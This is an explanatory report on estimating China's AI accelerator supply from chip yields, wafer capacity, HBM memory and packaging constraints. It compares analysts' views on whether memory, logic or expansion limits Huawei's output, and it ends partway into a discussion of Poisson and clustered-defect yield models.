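# Estimating usable AI compute from chip yields and manufacturing learning curves

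## How wafers become accelerators, and how to count them

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip that does the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. To make one, a factory prints circuits on a disc of silicon (a wafer), cuts the disc into rectangles (dies), discards the ones that don't work, and joins the rest to stacks of fast memory in a single package. Some of the product fails at every stage. An analyst who knows how many wafers a country's factories start and what share survives each stage can estimate the number of finished accelerators, then multiply by their rated speed to get the computing power they add.

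Easier methods exist for Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, because it reports its revenue and has disclosed some of its shipments. China's output is harder to estimate because its chipmakers publish little about it. The United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips and the equipment for making them since October 2022. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes the history of these restrictions. In December 2024, the United States added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. How well these controls work depends partly on how many accelerators China can make for itself, a number outsiders have to estimate from the factors that determine it.

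### From wafer to package

The wafers used for accelerators are 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, builds transistors and wiring on each wafer in layers. Each wafer that enters the line is a wafer start, and the industry measures a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month. The best mass-production process at SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading foundry, is N+3. It fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. That is half the density of the process that Nvidia has chosen for its Rubin chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. People usually describe such processes in nanometres ("7 nm", "5 nm"). Grunewald and Phenicie point out that the number no longer matches any dimension on the chip and works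 more like a generation label.

A logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Printing equipment limits a single die to roughly 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put two or more side by side in one package. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, does this in its Ascend line. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, a problem that is worst on a process as immature as SMIC's.

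Logic dies sit idle when memory can't supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the supply by stacking memory dies right beside the logic and connecting the two with thousands of very short wires. China's two notable HBM makers are CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, and the smaller XMC, whose HBM output Epoch AI models at a tenth of CXMT's. Both are early in their expansion, and some of the stacks they start fail in bonding or testing.

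The last stage is packaging, which joins the logic dies and HBM stacks into one device on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring and no transistors. A packaging failure can ruin working logic dies and memory. Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done assembly work for the world's chip companies for decades, and Epoch AI counts packaging among China's relative strengths.

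Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon design accelerators but depend on other companies for most of these steps. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts every source of chips its author could find, puts Cambricon's sales to date at about 170,000 chips.

### The supply calculation

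The logic side is a plain product:

*Good logic dies = wafer starts × share allocated × dies per wafer × die yield*

The share allocated is the part of a factory's wafers that goes to the chip in question. SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors, and several designers want capacity on them. Die yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work well enough to use. WikiChip, a reference site on chips, also includes in overall yield the share of whole wafers that survive the line and the share of finished chips that pass burn-in (a period of running under stress to expose early failures). A short calculation can include the first in wafer starts and the second in packaging yield, but leaving them out makes the answer too high.

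The number of dies per wafer is a matter of geometry. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too large a figure, because rectangles don't tile a circle and the ones that cross the rim are useless. The usual formula, which WikiChip leaves aside but the chip-services site AnySilicon gives, subtracts an allowance for the rim:

*Dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ (√2 × s)*

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter, *A* is the die's area and *s* is the length of its side, assuming the die is square. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the die's diagonal. For a 300 mm wafer and a 665 mm² die, the first term is 106 and the second is 26, leaving about 80 dies. For a 400 mm² die, the terms are 177 and 33, leaving about 143. Cutting the die's area by 40% therefore raises the count by almost 80%, somewhat more than the change in area alone would give, because smaller dies waste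 less of the wafer's edge.

This is an approximation. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) compares several versions with exact counts and gives the coefficients that make each one accurate enough for a die's area and shape. Wafers also lose a little silicon to the lanes where the saw cuts. An error of a few dies in 80 hardly matters when die yield is uncertain by a factor of two.

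Good logic dies are only one of the things an accelerator needs. The full calculation is

*Accelerators = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per package), (good stacks ÷ stacks per package) and (packaging capacity), × packaging yield*

where packaging capacity is the number of packages that assembly lines can start in the period. The same inputs matter outside China: Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* follows logic wafers, advanced packaging and HBM for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Whichever input runs out first sets total output. It is the binding constraint, and a surplus of anything else does not help until somebody relaxes it.

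This example uses invented round numbers. Suppose a country's foundry devotes 120,000 wafers a year to an accelerator, with 80 dies on each wafer and a die yield of 30%. That gives 2.88 million good dies. Each package needs two dies and eight memory stacks, so there are enough dies for 1.44 million packages. Memory makers supply 4 million good stacks, enough for 500,000 packages. Assembly lines can start a million packages a year, and 80% of the packages they start work when finished. Memory therefore limits assembly to 500,000 packages, and output is 500,000 × 80%, or 400,000 accelerators. The table shows how output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

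| Change | Pairs of good dies | Packages the memory can fill | Packaging capacity | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Die yield doubles to 60% | 2,880,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Die yield falls to 10% | 480,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 384,000 |
| Memory supply doubles | 1,440,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Memory supply triples | 1,440,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
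| Packaging yield rises to 90% | 1,440,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 450,000 |

In this invented country, doubling die yield would not increase the year's accelerator output, because there are already more logic dies than the memory supply can match. Die yield would have to fall to about 10.4% before logic became the limit. Packaging yield affects output whichever input is the limit, because it multiplies the final count.

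An estimate based on one input is therefore only an upper bound. Epoch AI projects Huawei's output through 2028 from HBM supply, and says its figures would still hold as upper bounds if logic or packaging turned out to be the tighter constraint. An estimate based on SMIC's wafers is also an upper bound. If the two estimates differ, the lower one is the better guide, provided the inputs are right.

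Designers can also shift the bottleneck by changing how much memory and logic each accelerator uses. The 910C carries 128 GB of memory, which takes eight stacks of the 16 GB type that Huawei had stockpiled. The 950DT, a version of the Ascend 950, has four stacks. In the invented example, switching from eight stacks to four would make the same memory enough for a million packages. Another version, the 950PR, probably uses slower memory instead of HBM. A chip with more logic per gigabyte would also stretch scarce memory further, but Epoch AI notes that it could shift the bottleneck to SMIC's wafers.

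Accelerator models need different combinations of parts, so the calculation has to be done separately for each one. The 96 GB 950DT, for example, needs 24 GB memory stacks and can't use the old 16 GB ones, so a company can be short of memory for one accelerator while it has memory to spare for another.

Assumptions about timing can change an estimate of accelerator output more than most disputes about yield. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and a finished accelerator. It also treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as the rate the company reaches at the end of the year, which is well above the year's average. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expects CXMT's HBM lines to go from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity climbs steadily, and only chips from wafers started by the end of July can be finished by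 December, about 110,000 wafers go into 2026's accelerators, even with the last five months of 2025 counted at the full 5,000 a month. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would give 360,000. In Epoch AI's model, the two adjustments cut Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM by a factor of four.

### From accelerators to computing power

One accelerator may do ten times the work of another, so the common unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The 910C does not handle the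 8-bit floating-point format natively, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds for that chip.

Huawei's estimated 1.5 million chips for 2026 are about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, though, Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, at 880,000 against 23 million.

It also changes how to interpret a gain in chips per wafer. A wafer with no defects would yield 40 pairs of 910C dies or 71 pairs of Ascend 950 dies. The 910C is rated at roughly 0.77 of an H100 and the 950 at about half, so the wafer is worth about 31 H100-equivalents if used for 910Cs and 36 if used for 950s. Switching to the 950 therefore gives nearly 80% more accelerators but only about 17% more computing power. This comparison leaves out the smaller die's main advantage, its higher yield, because it assumes no defects.

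H100-equivalents measure only theoretical arithmetic speed, which leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. For inference, or running a trained model, the most important omission is memory bandwidth, because the chip must read the model's parameters repeatedly. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay under US limits on arithmetic speed, and it counts as only 0.15 of an H100. But it has unusually high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving models. The choice of unit also affects how far behind Huawei appears. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei relied only on Chinese-made HBM, its production in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's measured by arithmetic speed and 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth.

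Chip counts also leave out networking. Large models run across many chips, which spend part of their time waiting for one another. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that all of them can exchange data at full speed. Huawei links 384, and its plans for 2026 include a system of 8,192 in which distant chips share connections that may become congested. Whether the larger system makes up for weaker chips depends on the workload and on how well the software keeps traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the figures needed to determine this.

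Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 words or word fragments per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

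Epoch AI has since built a measure that includes memory and the links between chips. Its overview, *AI chips*, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that measure, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are still the practical unit for estimating supply because almost every published figure uses them. But they probably overstate Huawei's capacity for training and may understate its capacity for inference where memory is the limit.

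### What "a country's supply" can mean

A calculation that starts from SMIC's wafers measures only what China makes, but people who ask how much compute China has often mean something wider. ChinaTalk's count, which runs to roughly the end of 2025, divides the total into four parts.

| Source of compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
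| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Chinese companies' own chips make up a little under a third of this total. Even a perfect estimate of domestic production would not reduce the uncertainty in the rest, which includes the two parts with the widest ranges.

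Even the domestic row mixes chips made in China with chips only designed there. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the row, and a good part of Huawei's past output used foreign-made dies and memory. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory, from Samsung or SK Hynix, inside the 910C. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US controls. Chips that a foreign foundry makes for a Chinese firm count toward what the firm can sell but not toward what SMIC can make, so dividing Huawei's 2025 shipments by SMIC's wafer starts gives a yield estimate that is too high.

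Counting compute by location gives yet another result. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, including China's own production, and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk's figures roughly agree, though they cover different dates. Excluding compute accessed remotely, they put China at 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of an assumed world total of 20 million. Including it raises the share to 14%.

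Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of leading AI models do not own the chips they train and run them on. Chinese developers, for example, rent on a large scale in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's sales figures also include some chips that are not yet in use, because they cover chips ready for installation, and some of those wait a while for a data centre. Huawei's 880,000 for 2026 is a single year's production, whereas ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is a stock built up over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

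A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If the rule holds, the largest figure in ChinaTalk's table will shrink, and Chinese developers will depend more on what SMIC and CXMT can produce.

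## Three views of what limits China's accelerator output

Huawei sells as many Ascend chips as it can make. Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the bottleneck is now supply, not promotion, according to the Chinese business news site Huxiu (*华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货*, 2026). Huawei has also postponed a wider launch abroad because it can't yet meet demand at home (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

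Supply rather than demand limits China's accelerator output, but analysts disagree about which input is the constraint. Some think China will run out of high-bandwidth memory first, while others think it will run out of good logic dies first. A third group expects new factories and better yields to lift both limits soon. These groups overlap. SemiAnalysis made the best-known case that memory is the limit, and it also published a widely repeated forecast of growth at SMIC.

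### The memory-limited view

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) presents SemiAnalysis's view. It estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and forecasts 805,000 for 2025. Many of those chips contained dies from TSMC, and SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out within nine months. It did not think losing it would matter much, because SMIC was ready to take over. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs (the older, single-die chip), more than Huawei could find memory for.

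For 2026, they forecast that Huawei could build over 5 million 910Cs if there were enough memory for every advanced logic die China could make. But they expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks, which they considered enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million stacks would be enough for 250,000, while 300,000 would require 2.4 million.

The 5 million figure requires 10 million good dies, which depends on generous assumptions. The accompanying capacity estimates imply that SMIC will average about 52,500 advanced wafers a month over 2026. If Huawei got half of those for Ascend, with 80 dies on each wafer, it would reach 10 million good dies at a yield of 40%. Other analysts' figures for 2025 are well below that for both wafers and yield. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers a month, mainly for Ascend, with a yield of 30% by the end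 of the year, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The SemiAnalysis report also states that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies per month, which is impossible because those wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies, including defective ones. The intended figure was presumably millions per year.

The argument that memory is the limit doesn't depend on the 5 million figure, though. Huawei needs 600,000 good dies to use up the memory for 300,000 910Cs. At a yield of 30%, that takes 25,000 wafers a year, or about 2,100 a month, which is a small part of any published estimate of China's advanced capacity. Even if SMIC is much worse at making large dies than SemiAnalysis thinks, Chinese-made HBM still runs out first.

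Patel and colleagues also argue that the supply of logic is easier to increase. When they wrote, SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its advanced lines because phone processors made better business sense. Huawei could raise that share by making fewer phone chips. This wouldn't leave China short of phones, because other Chinese brands can still order their chips from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has also had networking chips and server processors made at TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for accelerators.

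CXMT has plenty of wafers but no comparable slack in the short run. It could process a little over 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, nearly all for ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its memory wafers. But CXMT lacked the equipment to convert its lines to HBM, which requires cutting deep vertical connections through each memory die so that the dies can be stacked. Patel and colleagues thought this conversion was inevitable but expected both it and the improvement in yields to take time. On their account, memory remains a bottleneck for some years, and well-aimed export controls could prolong it.

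Those who think memory is the main limit also cite trade talks with Washington, in which Chinese officials asked for looser controls on HBM but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This fits a memory shortage, but it is weak evidence, because negotiators ask for what they think they can get, and Washington was unlikely to loosen controls on lithography.

Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in 2026 with newer information. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends that year, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. The rest depend on old stock, smuggled memory or slower substitutes. Epoch AI also sees the shortage reflected in the design of the Ascend 950. The 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM, entered mass production at the start of the year, when CXMT was making very little HBM. The 950DT, which needs HBM, comes later, as CXMT's output grows. Huawei sells the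 950PR for processing the user's prompt, the part of inference where slow memory does the least harm, and keeps its scarce HBM for generating the answer.

This redesign also exposed a weakness in Patel and colleagues' original argument. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference, and expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. If Epoch AI is right, half of Huawei's 2026 output uses this slower memory.

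Prices in autumn 2026 at least partly fit the memory view. Quotes for the 950DT rose 20% to 50% in two months, and Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, attributes the rise mainly to the cost of HBM. The price of the 950PR also rose, from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, but HBM can't directly explain that increase if the chip contains none. Higher prices for other kinds of memory could explain it, as could a shortage of logic dies or strong demand.

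### The logic-limited view

People who think logic is the limit point to SMIC's equipment. Leading foundries print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds up each fine layer through several rounds of printing and etching, called multi-patterning. Every extra round takes machine time and can add defects. In April 2025, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce (2025) relayed doubts from the newspaper Commercial Times that SMIC's N+3 process could compete on cost using multi-patterning. Defects ruin a larger share of accelerators than of phone chips because accelerator dies are several times larger.

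JP Morgan's analysts made much lower estimates than SemiAnalysis. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, a copy of an article by the journalist Anton Shilov, reports JP Morgan's estimates in units of 700 mm² dies, each about the size of the 910B's die.

| JP Morgan's estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, dies from Chinese factories | 600,000–650,000 | 800,000–850,000 | not reported |
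| Cambricon, large chips from SMIC | 25,000–30,000 | 300,000–350,000 | 450,000–480,000 |

Each 910C takes two dies, so the 2026 dies would make at most 425,000 of them. For 2025, the two firms' figures differ by a factor of about four. SemiAnalysis's figures of one million 910Cs and half a million 910Bs amount to about 2.5 million dies from SMIC.

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the US Commerce Department, gave a still lower estimate. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues rejected that figure as far too low. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 production is four times as high, although some of the difference may come from dies that TSMC had already made.

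JP Morgan's figures imply that memory, rather than logic, limits the number of accelerators with Chinese HBM, because 400,000 or more 910Cs would need more than CXMT's 2 million stacks. Logic becomes the tighter limit only if Huawei finds memory elsewhere, and it apparently has in 2026. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate contain about as much silicon as 1.2 million of JP Morgan's 700 mm² dies, roughly 50% more than JP Morgan expected Huawei to get. Either SMIC has done considerably better than the bank expected, or Huawei will make fewer 950s than Epoch AI estimates.

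JP Morgan's analysts also think SMIC is slow. They estimate six months from the start of a wafer to a finished die and two more for packaging and module assembly, or eight months in all for an Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* compares this with about three months at TSMC, but the TSMC figure seems to leave out packaging. 3DTested gives 90 to 100 days for TSMC to process a 7 nm wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging, or four to five months in total. SMIC is still much slower, and multi-patterning can't be the whole reason, because TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines and didn't take nearly as long. Shilov suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better scanners, or slower tools and less automation.

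A factory running steadily finishes as many wafers each month as it starts, before losses, however long its production cycle is. But a long cycle delays the benefit of expansion. With an eight-month cycle, every accelerator finished in 2026 comes from a wafer that entered the line by the end of April. On SemiAnalysis's path, SMIC's capacity at that point would have been about 50,000 wafers a month, not the 60,000 forecast for the year. Capacity that SMIC added over the summer can't contribute finished chips until 2027.

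Competition from phone processors for wafers may limit accelerator output as much as yield does. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and one recent phone processor has a 137 mm² die, so about 460 fit on a wafer. At Epoch AI's illustrative yield of 70%, making ten million of these processors a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month. That is more than Huawei would need to make enough 910C dies to use all of CXMT's 2026 HBM. If China's advanced output is as low as 20,000 wafers a month, processors for 40 million phones a year would take about half of it.

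Huawei's rivals want the same production lines. Cambricon aims to ship about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, including up to 300,000 of its best chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690. (JP Morgan's estimate for Cambricon is close to the 300,000 figure.) In *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), TrendForce doubts that Cambricon can get the wafers. It lists seven designers that rely on SMIC's N+2 process for their high-end chips, including Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* points out that SMIC can't give Cambricon more capacity without taking it from other important customers. By July 2026, Liang and Li (2026) counted 15 competing firms in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*.

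Central and local governments help decide how much of the capacity for these wafers each designer receives, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which republishes a Nikkei Asia investigation. Huawei comes first and Cambricon second. Donnie Teng, a chip analyst at Nomura, says in the article that the designers' prospects depend on their access to advanced production inside China. The share allocated, a term in the supply calculation, is therefore partly a political decision. It could change quickly, as SemiAnalysis argues, and outsiders will have trouble predicting when.

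TrendForce also doubts that SMIC can expand much, because US controls restrict its purchases of important equipment and spare parts. SMIC is replacing foreign machines with Chinese ones, which TrendForce thinks is making its production lines less stable. But TrendForce's case is partly out of date. In December 2025 it described N+3 as "occasionally mentioned", with yields too low for economical production. Huawei has since put the Ascend 950 into mass production on N+3. This shows that SMIC can make accelerators on N+3 in quantity, but not how many dies it discards.

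The best recent evidence for the logic view comes from Huawei. Yu Chengdong, who built up its phone business, has conceded that China's advanced chip capacity can't meet the needs of phones and AI chips at the same time, Huxiu reported in October 2026. SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of 2025. Huawei could still favour Ascend over phones, so Yu's remark doesn't flatly contradict that forecast. But it does mean that making more Ascend dies leaves less capacity for phone chips, and Huawei has so far been unwilling to give up phone chips entirely.

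### The expansion view

Supporters of the expansion view often accept that memory and logic are in short supply today, but they think a forecast for 2027 or 2028 should give more weight to how fast the supply of both is growing. They start from SMIC's advanced capacity, for which published figures vary widely.

| Source | What it counts | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm class and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
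| KrASIA | All China, 7 nm and 5 nm class | Under 20,000 in 2026; goal of 100,000 within one to two years |
| Tom's Hardware | 22 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Patel and colleagues call their numbers conservative, but those numbers start at more than twice the level that Nikkei Asia's sources gave for the whole country. The third row includes older processes, and its 2025 range is barely large enough to include 45,000 wafers at 7 nm and below. Some of the gap may arise because SemiAnalysis estimates what the equipment could process, while Nikkei Asia's sources were describing output. The claim about 5 million 910Cs depends heavily on which figure is used. Half of 20,000 wafers a month would hold 9.6 million Ascend dies a year, so Huawei could not reach 5 million two-die chips even if every die worked.

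The forecasts also differ in speed. SemiAnalysis's forecast rises by a third each year. Nikkei Asia's sources describe a national goal of growing fivefold in one to two years, and one of them mentioned a further 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. These targets deserve less weight because they are ambitions. An executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that expanding so fast remains hard under the restrictions. Nikkei Asia's sources also doubted that even a drastic increase would meet local demand.

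Other Chinese companies are also building chip factories alongside SMIC. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and runs a group of factories through related firms, and cite reporting that these could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. By their count, Huawei's group spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27% from the year before, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It has its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, which raised $2.8 billion. Nikkei Asia names two of the firms: PengXinWei, which runs pilot lines for Huawei's chip development, and Dongguan Guangmao, founded in late 2023, which aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is also moving into advanced chips with some technical help from Huawei.

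It is unclear how much of this has reached production. In 2026, Tom's Hardware still wrote that Huawei's two dedicated plants could exceed SMIC's comparable lines once fully running. Shilov doubted in 2025 that Huawei's own factory was good enough yet for data-centre chips. A new factory also has to raise its own yield, even if SMIC's engineers help.

Huawei's production targets give some idea of what the company thinks it can make. In September 2025, people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that it would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice the 2025 number, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carries the report. That total is exactly enough for 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 of a planned four-die chip. But it includes dies Huawei already had in stock, so it isn't a forecast of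 what SMIC would make. The same sources said reports that China's chip industry would triple its output in 2026 were unrealistic, partly because of poor yields.

Outside estimates of recent output also differ widely. Bloomberg's sources described 600,000 as twice the 2025 level, which puts 910C output that year at around 300,000. Patel and colleagues estimated 653,000.

Huawei now wants to make 750,000 of the 950PR alone in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in total. That total is about twice the number of chips in the 2025 plan but needs only about a third more silicon, assuming the four-die chip would have used dies as large as the 910C's. Most of the apparent growth comes from smaller dies and fewer dies per chip, so chip counts can grow much faster than factory capacity.

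Analysts with no stake in Huawei's plans also see room for growth. Mark Li of Bernstein Research told Nikkei Asia that checks with suppliers show China's leading chipmakers in "expansion mode", and that Chinese equipment makers have made real progress in most areas except lithography. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes how Huawei could produce large volumes at reasonable yields if SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and Huawei uses advanced packaging to join smaller dies. The Ascend 950 already combines two 400 mm² dies in this way.

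China's memory output is forecast to grow faster than its logic output. SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT's HBM lines to go from 30,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. That would more than triple CXMT's HBM capacity in two years, while SMIC's advanced wafer output is forecast to grow by a third a year. If both forecasts are right, a shortage of Chinese HBM will limit accelerator output less and less, and logic could become the limit because it grows more slowly. Huawei is also designing its own HBM, which it is due to present at ISSCC, a leading chip conference, in February 2027, according to *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), from the Japanese technology site すまほん!!. A conference paper is evidence of a working design, but it doesn't show that a factory can make it by the million.

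News from autumn 2026 gives the expansion view mixed support. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) puts the launch of the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will arrive three quarters early, but also that Huawei admits supply can't keep up with demand. An earlier launch date doesn't show how many chips Huawei will supply.

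SMIC reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report in China's state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who expect much greater breakthroughs over the next three years. The results are poor evidence about accelerators, because SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited the better-than-expected quarter to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. AI data centres need many of these chips, but making them doesn't require the most advanced lines. Channel Insider (2026) had reported in August that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity and considering more equipment and faster work on new lines, and that demand was especially strong for older processes.

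The people running these companies expect shortages to continue. Zhao expects AI chip supply to stay tight into 2027 and memory supply to catch up with demand in mid or late 2028, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Huxiu reported that Xu expects global AI chip supply to match demand in about 2029 and thinks China may take longer. Both men have reasons to encourage early orders, but a long shortage is compatible with fast expansion because demand is growing too.

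### Where the views part

Apart from the number of wafers SMIC can process, the disagreement comes down to four things:

- Die yield. SemiAnalysis thinks even its own cautious yields leave SMIC with dies to spare, while TrendForce sees low yields as a reason that designers can't grow.
- The speed of learning. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's yields to improve faster than its forecast assumes. TrendForce thinks the change to Chinese equipment is holding them back. SMIC's slow cycle also hurts here: if a wafer takes six months, engineers can follow a change through the whole process only twice a year, against almost four times at TSMC.
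- Losses in stacking and packaging. CXMT's supply depends on how many of its HBM stacks work, as well as on how many wafers it converts. On the packaging side, Bloomberg's sources partly blamed the difficulty of joining two dies for the shortage of 910Cs in 2025.
- Supply from outside domestic production. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, memory would be the limit in 2026 on either SemiAnalysis's or JP Morgan's figures for logic. Foreign stocks, smuggling and substitute memory raise that limit, and the more of them Huawei can get, the more its output depends on SMIC.

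## How die yield depends on defects and die size

A die yield percentage means little without the size of the die, yet most arguments about SMIC's output rely on a single percentage. A factory where 70% of phone processors work may lose more than 80% of its accelerator dies on the same process because those dies are larger. Yield formulas convert the yield for one die into an estimate for another. They also help show which published figures for SMIC actually conflict.

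### The Poisson formula

Only some of the defects that a wafer picks up in production stop a die from working. Defect density, written *D*, is the average number of these fatal defects per square centimetre. A die with an area of *A* square centimetres has *D* × *A* fatal defects on average, and it works only if it has none.

To find the chance of that, divide the die into a huge number, *n*, of equal patches. If defects land independently and are equally likely to land anywhere, each patch has a chance of *DA/n* of containing one. The chance that every patch is clean is (1 − *DA/n*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and as *n* grows this approaches

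*Y = exp(−DA)*

Here *Y* is the die yield and exp(−*DA*) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −*DA*. When dies average one defect each, the yield is 37% rather than zero, because some dies have two or three defects and others have none. Doubling the die area squares the yield, so 37% becomes 14%.

Epoch AI uses this reasoning to compare Huawei's phone processors with its accelerators. Its illustrative 70% yield for the 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone processor implies a defect density of −ln(0.7) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, the formula gives yields of about 35% for a 400 mm² die, 18% for a 665 mm² die and 12% for an 800 mm² die.

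### Why clustered defects do less damage

Real defects tend to cluster, so they are not independent. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, reports that as early as 1964 engineers found that the Poisson formula predicted much too low a yield for large chips, and that they later traced the error to clustering.

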